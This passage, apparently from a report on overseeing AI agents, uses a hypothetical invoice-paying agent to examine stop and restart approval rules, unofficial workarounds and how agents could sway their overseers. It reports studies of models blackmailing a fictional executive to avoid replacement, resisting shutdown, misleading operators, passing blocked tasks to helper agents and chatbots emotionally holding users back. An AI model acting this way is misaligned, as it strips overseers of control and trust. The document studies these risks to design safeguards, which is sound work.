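The barcode figures have the same problem. The simple average of 10.3% and 62.7% is 36.5%, but pooling the doses gives 11.3%, because the American log covers more than 50 times as many. Neither average describes any hospital, since the Americans counted overrides in a log and the Dutch counted every departure from procedure that an observer saw. The wholesaler has to measure for itself how often its staff bypass a restart quorum, because it can't work that out from any published rate.

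### How people answer an agent's requests

Programming agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The company attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after seeing many requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent proposed, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

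Planting a bad request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why about five in six testers failed to refuse the command early on. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which an AI model reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

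Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to spot. Adding human approvers like these to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People without a software background also approve too much, though they are selective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw, or 40%, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Nearly all of them allowed an unrequested call to the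 airport, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Another group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved 133 (67%) of the 199 unrequested actions that reached them. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the finding that people put off deciding. The wholesaler should settle what it can before an incident, for example by having the launching software check for the disputed account number instead of asking the approvers about it.

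Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 130 of them (64%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do it than everyone else. The survey relies on self-reports, but few people would exaggerate this habit.

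Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files. Perhaps the changes give them something concrete to check, which permission requests often don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically. Permission requests typically show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

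The wholesaler's approvers should therefore see a description of what a restart would allow, not just a version number and a green button. For example, the request could read, "The agent will be able to pay up to £40,000 a day to these 212 suppliers. The bank details of three of them changed this month."

A dozen restart requests a year shouldn't tire the approvers. But the treasurer may also approve fifty expenses and payments a day, and a restart request in the same queue could get the same eight seconds of attention. Restart requests should arrive separately and look different. The company should also avoid sending every minor settings change to the quorum. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, finds that sending more decisions to a reviewer who tires can make the result less safe.

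### Unofficial restarts

Staff can often resume the agent's work without restarting the stopped program. Each route in the table depends on a stop or approval that is too loosely defined.

| Route | Why it works | Rule that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a copy on another server | The stop applies to one running program | A stop suspends the payment credentials of every copy |
| Give the invoices to the agent that orders stock | Nobody stopped that agent | No agent may pay suppliers until the quorum approves |
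| Call the restart a test | Tests need no approval | Test copies can reach only a dummy bank |
| Let the agent use a clerk's login | Its payments look like the clerk's own | Each payment from a staff login needs a code from that person's phone |
| Collect signatures in advance | The signatures aren't tied to an incident | An approval covers one incident and one version of the program, and expires after a day |

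The first two rules apply the block to the task and to the credentials needed for it. The wholesaler would define the task by its effects, as anything that sends money to a supplier or changes a supplier's bank details, and list every credential that can do either. When an operator presses stop, the bank suspends every listed credential held by software. The launching software can get new credentials, which last a day, only after the quorum votes. The contractor's copy could still run on Wednesday, but the bank would reject its payments.

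This works only if the list is complete. OpenAI overlooked a little-used version of its model for several days in July 2026, and a company can similarly forget a credential that a contractor created for a test. The block can also be too broad. If payroll shares the invoice agent's bank account and credentials, blocking them would stop wages too, and someone would soon demand an exception. A separate account for supplier payments avoids this.

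An agent may also look for a way around the block without anyone asking it to. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, explains that agents are designed to try another route when a user refuses a request. One interviewee refused several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. If the stock agent can't order more cardboard until the supplier is paid, it might try to pay the invoice itself or pass the job to another agent.

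An agent can make a blocked task look authorised by passing it to a helper agent, because, as Anthropic explains, the helper receives its instructions as if they came from the user. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another. It also stops the agent and turns to a person after refusing it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The wholesaler could check its list of blocked tasks at each handover and raise an alarm if an agent repeatedly tries to reach the bank.

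Standing permissions need similar treatment. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A clerk who once gave the stock agent permanent access to the payment tool has probably forgotten it by the time of an incident. Auto mode suspends users' broadest standing permissions while it is on, and a stop could do the same for every permission related to payments.

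Software, like people, can misapply an old approval. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something in the session for consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action. The launching software could make the same mistake if it has to decide whether last month's signatures cover today's restart. Putting an incident number and an expiry date on each approval removes the need for that decision.

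Technical rules can't prevent every workaround, because the clerks must still be able to pay urgent invoices by hand. A clerk could ask a chatbot to prepare the payment list and then type it into the bank's website without checking it. The AI's mistakes would then reach the bank under the clerk's name. Clerks paying by hand should therefore take account numbers from old bank statements, which the fraudster's email could not have changed.

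### Measuring the restart control

To find the share of restarts that bypass the procedure, the wholesaler needs a record that the people bypassing it don't control. It could compare the bank's list of payments sent by software with the quorum's list of approved restarts. If automatic payments resumed 15 times in a year and the quorum approved 12 restarts, a fifth of the restarts were unofficial. Counting only the requests on the approval page would reveal none of these, for the same reason that Koppel and colleagues' log missed the barcodes on the doorjambs. Many organisations would first have to start keeping records, since only 41 of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

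The time spent on each approval can expose the worst cases of routine approval, since nobody can review an incident in eight seconds. A long time is only weak evidence of careful review, though, as the circuit-board experiment suggested.

Refusals are harder to interpret. In the earlier figures, nine in ten proposed restarts are sound, and each approver refuses 10% of those and 80% of the rest. An approver should then refuse about 17% of requests, or two a year out of 12. But an approver who is working properly still has an 11% chance of refusing none in a year, so the wholesaler shouldn't draw conclusions from one quiet year. After two years without a refusal, that chance is about 1%, and somebody should look at how the approver reviews requests. The company should not set a target for refusals, for the same reason that it should not pay for them.

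Planting fake requests among the real ones is the most direct way to measure approvers' attention, and it extends the earlier suggestion of using practice cases to give them feedback. Approvers should not know which requests are real. The launching software has to recognise a planted request and ignore any approval of it. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text its testers saw, so nothing ran if a tester approved the dangerous command.

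Small numbers limit this test too. An approver who misses one fault in five has a 41% chance of catching all of four planted faults. An approver would have to catch 14 in a row to make a miss rate that high implausible by the usual 5% standard, and that would take more than three years at four tests a year. Combining all three approvers' results gives a useful average within about a year, but it could hide one weak approver. The planted faults should also vary, because approvers who have learned to look for changed bank details may miss a payment limit with an extra zero.

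The company should also track how long staff wait for a justified restart. If unofficial restarts become more common as the wait grows, a faster procedure will probably help more than another warning to staff.

### Whether to allow an emergency restart

Hospital record systems limit which patients' files each employee may open, but often include an emergency exception that lets staff go past the limit if they give a reason. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely to count as exceptions. The hospital couldn't realistically check for misuse because the log was huge and many of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

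Emergency restarts at the wholesaler could also become routine. If the ordinary procedure takes two days and the emergency one takes ten minutes, staff will start to treat every late invoice as an emergency. Even moderate use of the emergency procedure would undo most of the quorum's benefit. Suppose one approver can authorise an emergency restart, and a quarter of unsafe requests take that route. With the earlier error rates, about 5.6% of unsafe requests would then succeed, seven times as many as with a unanimous panel of three alone.

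Refusing any emergency route is probably worse. A supplier who won't deliver until Friday's payment arrives is a real problem, and staff under enough pressure will restart the agent on the contractor's test server, with no spending limit and no record. The wholesaler should first try to pay such suppliers by hand, which makes most emergency restarts unnecessary. For the rest, it could allow the open emergency order described earlier for executives, if the order expires the same evening. The outside accountant would review each use the next day.

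The person ordering the restart should have to write the reason in their own words instead of picking "urgent business need" from a menu. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons were a useful guide to how the hospital could meet the same needs through ordinary access. If staff at the wholesaler keep writing that the treasurer was travelling, the company needs a deputy treasurer. If they keep naming the same three suppliers, the company could pay those suppliers by standing order and leave the agent off.

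## How AI systems influence the people who could stop them

The people who stop and restart the wholesaler's invoice agent also work with it every day. They read its summaries, ask it questions and depend on it to pay suppliers, so it can affect their judgement of whether it is safe to run. It could do this in four ways:

- It controls much of what they know. Its daily summary might leave out the change of bank details.
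- It can persuade them. If a clerk asks about the new account, it might argue convincingly that the supplier changed banks.
- It can win their attachment or sympathy, so that switching it off feels unkind or like a loss.
- It can offer or threaten consequences, for instance by promising to finish the month's accounts early or threatening to reveal something it has read in an operator's email.

AI systems can influence the people who could stop them even when no one intends it. A summary may omit the crucial fact because the model rated it as unimportant. An agent that does its job well also makes its operators dependent on it, which gives them a reason to hope that nothing is wrong.

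### Wrong information from an AI

Suppose the agent writes the incident report for the approvers and cites a letter confirming the supplier's new account, but the letter came from the fraudster. An experiment with doctors suggests that such a citation could do a lot of harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with advice from a language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they also resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%.

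The physicians themselves decided which answers had support, so some may have accepted the advice first and then read the source generously. Either way, having a source to read did not protect them. Overall, the advice still helped them, so a company that told its approvers to ignore the agent's reports would lose something useful.

Explanations don't seem to help people recognise bad advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

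People are also less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment that found this among 2,784 people labelling data with AI assistance. Those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer of its mistakes. An operator who likes the invoice agent and has to open three systems to check a bank account may let a mistake pass for both reasons.

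Checking an agent's work is harder than checking a single answer, because the person has to decide what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw programming agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but when a defect caused no visible failure, they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than others. An approver's stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

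A better display of an agent's work may make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent that operates a computer. When they saw the usual list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

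AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. An approver who doesn't know whether the agent is safe should say so, because that doubt is a good reason to keep the agent off.

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong but wasn't trying to mislead people. An agent that chose which facts to report in order to keep running could presumably mislead people more, but these studies don't measure how much more.

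### Persuasion in quizzes and political conversations

An agent can also argue its case. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on persuasion in which 888 people took a ten-question quiz that paid for correct answers and 354 others acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader, human or AI, had instructions to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

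| What the persuader argued for | Correct answers, working alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and did about twice as much damage as they did when it argued against the truth. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which AI models were more likely than human persuaders to increase people's agreement in conversation. But the advantage depends on the model. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans in the first study, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

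Claude's advantage also shrank with practice. It began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. Quiz takers who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

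This is mildly reassuring for the wholesaler, whose operators deal with the same agent for months. But the quiz takers saw a wrong argument on about half of the questions, while the invoice agent may be right about hundreds of suppliers before it defends a fraudulent account. By then its operators will have learned to believe it.

Researchers have also measured persuasion about politics, where there is usually no correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with a leading model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained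 a month later.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, but it also made them less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% with others. The false claims were apparently a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

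In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and good human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table gives the results for opinions on British policy.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Further points for AI |
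|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

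The AI could change what people did as well as what they said. In another experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

### From online volunteers to trained operators

Shifts on an opinion scale are hard to translate into votes, because a ten-point shift changes the decision only of someone who was already close to switching sides. The 2026 experiments also measured how many people switched, which is closer to the choice an approver makes. Among people who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

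The wholesaler's approvers are probably harder to persuade than these volunteers. The volunteers had little to lose, and Liu and colleagues did not let theirs search the web. The treasurer can phone the supplier to check, and the question has a definite answer. Knowing the subject may also help. In the political experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among better-informed people and by 7.0 points among less-informed people.

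The AI's influence also fades with time, and had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the political conversations. That offers little protection during an incident, because an approver who votes an hour after the conversation does so when the influence is strongest. The agent can also speak to the approver again the next day, and the researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations on one issue add up.

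Operators may be easier to influence in other respects. The volunteers were talking to a stranger, but the treasurer may have relied on the agent for a year. Much of the evidence about an incident may also come from the agent's own records, so a persuasive agent could supply both the argument and the facts an approver would use to check it.

The best evidence about professional decisions comes from medicine, and it is mixed. The 46 physicians often accepted wrong advice that seemed to have a source. But *AI Consilium* also describes a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Those doctors evidently did not adopt everything it suggested. Training probably makes people more selective but still liable to accept wrong advice. No participant in these experiments, in medicine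 or elsewhere, had to decide whether to stop or restart the AI advising them.

### Sympathy for a machine that objects

In an experiment reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half the participants, the robot objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared.

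Thirteen of 43 people left the robot on when it objected to being switched off, compared with 1 of 42 when it said nothing. Those who switched it off took about ten seconds on average after an objection, instead of five. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong. Whether the robot had chatted about itself earlier or kept to its task made no significant difference to how many people left it on.

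The students had no reason to switch the robot off, and leaving it on did no harm. A clerk who has just seen money go to a fraudster has a reason to stop the invoice agent, which is text on a screen without a face or voice. The result still matters when the clerk is only slightly worried and could easily decide to wait.

Some commercial AI products already make emotional appeals when people try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. They had GPT-4o play the user, hold a short conversation and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye tried to hold the user back, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, which a public benefit corporation runs to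 promote wellbeing, made no such appeals. Commercial incentives probably explain some of the difference.

The researchers then measured the effect on 1,161 American adults, who talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five appeals.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds |
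| Claim that the chatbot exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds |

Appeals to curiosity kept people in the chat more effectively than appeals to pity. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment made people stay, but anger led some to write back and complain. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, so the appeals delayed people more than they changed their minds. In a later experiment, such appeals made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

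A delay of a minute or two may matter if an agent is sending payments. The invoice agent could produce a similar hook without any emotional language, such as "Before you stop me, you should see what I found in the other account." Even if the message is true, the clerk can press the stop button first and read it afterwards.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, users' attachment to GPT-4o contributed to OpenAI's decision to bring the model back. On 7 August, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Many users protested online, often under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped them through anxiety and depression.

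OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August it was available to all paid users by default. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

Affection for the model was only one reason users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Others complained mainly that the company had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts over eight months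 and found that users also disputed whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI had treated them reasonably.

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o is good evidence that users' attachment to a model can affect such decisions, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI was responding to that attachment and how much it was trying to keep paying customers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to replace it with a newer product, not because of an emergency. A company might resist a similar protest from users if it had stopped a model for attacking other computers.

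Still, the traits users missed were not entirely harmless. Wu reports that OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and that the company listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Some users may have wanted the model back partly because of a quality its developer considered a fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model never mentioned its retirement or asked anyone for help.

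The protesters could not restore GPT-4o themselves, but they influenced the executives who could. Purchasing staff at the wholesaler who like the agent might likewise press the approvers to restart it, even if the approvers have no attachment to it. This pressure would add to any from the approvers' superiors.

Users' attachment did not protect GPT-4o permanently. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so despite further protests. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI had tried to give its newer models some of the same warmth. Some users had already begun to build their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People who care enough about a stopped system may try to recreate it whatever its owner decides.

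### Dependence on a useful agent

The clerks may be reluctant to stop the invoice agent even if they feel no affection for it. After it has paid every supplier for a year, they may have forgotten which suppliers need a purchase order number and which give a discount for early payment. A needless stop that once cost £500 might then cost £2,000. An operator who weighs the costs sensibly will therefore want stronger evidence before stopping the agent, even though it is no safer than before.

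Dependence can also weaken operators' ability to judge the agent. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that software teams that hand over too much to AI lose their understanding of their own systems, and notice only when they need it. It cites work by Shaw and Nave (2026) on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with little scrutiny and become more confident even when the AI is wrong.

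Approving an agent's actions becomes harder as the agent does more. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, anticipate side effects, follow a multi-step plan and remember what the agent has already done. Current software is not designed to help with this. Approvers may therefore know least about the work when they have the most to check. How quickly this happens and how much it delays stops are still largely guesswork.

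### Offers and threats

An agent that reads a company's email may learn things that people want to hide. Anthropic explored this danger in 2025 in simulations it called agentic misalignment. In one, a model managing email at a fictional company read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude, often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan.

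The researchers built the scenario to see whether a model would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. They invented the people and messages, put the compromising information where the model would find it, and left it few other ways to prevent its replacement. These conditions seldom occur together in real offices. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such blackmail in real use. The simulations show that models could threaten people, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

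The blackmail tests also don't show how people respond to such threats, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might give in, or might stop the agent at once because of the threat. Blackmail would work best against an operator who has something to hide and can stop or restart the agent without anyone else knowing.

Operators should distinguish a threat from a warning. If the invoice agent reports that a stop will delay payments to forty suppliers, that is a warning, and the clerk needs to know. It is a threat if the agent says it will send a private email to the whole company, because the agent would be causing the harm itself. A false warning is harder to classify. An agent might falsely claim that stopping it would corrupt the accounts, and an operator who can't check may hesitate as long as if the claim were true.

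There is even less evidence for offers than for threats. The laboratory experiments on corruption found that people accept bribes from other people, and an agent with access to payments could offer to settle an operator's expense claim early. It could also promise to hide a mistake. Whether an AI agent would make such an offer to keep running, and whether an operator would accept it, is still conjecture.

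Some models have also resisted shutdown directly in tests, and Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could act strategically to avoid being stopped.

### How close the evidence comes to a real operator

The four routes and dependence differ in how closely they have been tested on people who have a duty to stop or restart an AI agent.

| Route | Evidence from people | What remains conjecture |
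|---|---|---|
| Information | Professionals and volunteers often accept wrong advice, even with sources or explanations | How far an agent could mislead operators by selecting facts in order to stay on |
| Persuasion | Volunteers change quiz answers, opinions and small donations | Whether trained operators would change a stop or restart decision |
| Sympathy and attachment | Students left an objecting robot on, and a company restored a model after protests | Whether the same would happen with an agent known to be dangerous |
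| Dependence | Users describe disruption when they lose a model they work with | How much dependence delays a justified stop |
| Threats | None, since models have threatened only simulated people | Whether a real operator would give in |
| Offers | None involving an AI agent | Whether agents would make them and operators accept |

The wholesaler should worry most about wrong information, because it is the risk with the best evidence from professionals and it can occur without a hostile agent or a gullible operator. Persuasion comes next, because studies of volunteers found large effects and the newest models are more persuasive than even expert humans. Blackmail would be more alarming than either, but a company that guarded only against threats would miss the more ordinary case, in which three busy people believe an agent's clear, confident and mistaken report.

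## Whether the asymmetry survives an agent that influences its operators

Asymmetric authority depends on how many people must agree to stop or restart an agent, so it protects less if the agent can influence their decisions. The danger is greatest if staying on helps the agent achieve its goals, and several theorists have worked out when it would.

### What an agent gains by staying on

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot that tries to serve a person would let that person switch it off. The robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U, and E means the average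 over the robot's uncertainty, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational person allows only plans with a positive value. The robot therefore loses nothing by waiting for that person's decision, and it does strictly better by waiting whenever the plan might turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the invoice agent is 90% sure that a payment is genuine. A genuine payment is worth £1,000 to the wholesaler, and a fraudulent one costs £5,000. Paying at once is worth £400 on average, while asking a clerk who never errs is worth £900. If the clerk misjudges a share e of both kinds of payment, asking is worth £900 − £1,400e, which is more than paying at once when e is below about 36%. An agent that is 99% sure should ask only if the clerk errs less than about 5% of the time. Overconfident agents therefore have less reason to accept correction, especially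 from people who often stop them needlessly.

The game covers one decision and one person, whose choice depends only on the plan's real value, so the robot cannot talk the person into anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of adding a second person to future work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the result can reverse when the robot has information that the person lacks. Even a robot helping a perfectly rational person then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, and allowing limited communication between them can make the robot defer less. The invoice agent also often has information that its operators lack.

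An agent that learns from experience may also learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, somebody shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it may learn to stay indoors. If people stop an invoice agent whenever it reports changed bank details, it might learn not to report them.

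Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the agent learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that a method called Q-learning does this in the long run, because it rates an action by the best step that could follow, even if an interruption forces a different step. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the steps the agent actually takes and needs a small change. The proofs assume that the designer has specified the right goal and that the agent keeps exploring. They also cover only what happens after somebody has pressed the button, so they don't apply to an agent that influences whether anybody presses it.

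*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under its first theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers to be off. ("Prefers" describes a pattern of choices and implies no feelings.) The theorem requires six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and does not mind interfering with the button as such.

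The second theorem shows why indifference to the button is hard to achieve. For example, an agent might be able to discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks all outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between a short run and a long one in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. In the other pairs, it has a reason to influence how long it runs. Under the third theorem, patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. An agent that would give up 50 facts now for 101 facts later would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

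Thornley lists misleading arguments, promises, threats and help from other agents among the ways an agent could keep people from pressing the shutdown button. Developers could train the agent to avoid each of these, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they thought of.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to stop gives the agent new information. An agent that cares about people's wishes should take the request as a sign that continuing may be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop. This is a good reason to expect many agents to stop when asked. The argument is weaker before the request, while a clerk is still deciding whether to make it.

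Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) includes that earlier stage in its definition of the problem. The agent first makes a decision that can affect the person's instruction, then decides whether to obey. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes it, one of Carey and Everitt's conditions for a well-behaved agent is that it ensures people order a shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than good on average. An invoice agent that hid the changed bank details would fail that condition even if it stopped as soon as somebody asked.

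In Thornley's theorems and the off-switch game, a shutdown is final, whereas a company can restart its agent. An agent with unfinished work then has more to gain by preventing a stop the longer it would stay off. If a three-person quorum takes two days to approve a restart and a single approver would take an hour, the quorum gives the agent a stronger incentive to prevent the stop. These models don't measure that effect, but it is a possible drawback of a strict restart rule.

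In tests, current models usually stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was real. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks, and the worst model failed in 11.7% of tests on one set. Some carried on after confirming the signature and gave unfinished work as the reason.

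Clear instructions make models less likely to avoid shutdown. In an earlier experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that asking for the next maths problem would shut them down. Three avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When another team told three models exactly how to comply, none avoided it. These experiments measure what models do once a request or warning arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score in their test by manipulating its operator into never making a request.

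### The wholesaler's figures with influence

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose the agent's influence lowers each operator's chance of stopping it when it is dangerous from 0.4 to 0.2, and raises each approver's chance of wrongly approving a restart from 0.2 to 0.5.

In the last column of the table, the same average influence comes through a single source. Half the time, the agent's daily summary hides the danger from all five operators. One briefing convinces all three approvers with probability 0.375. Otherwise everyone behaves as before.

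| | No influence | Influence on each person separately | Influence through one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five operators can stop the agent, and somebody does | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Two of the five must agree to stop it, and they do | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
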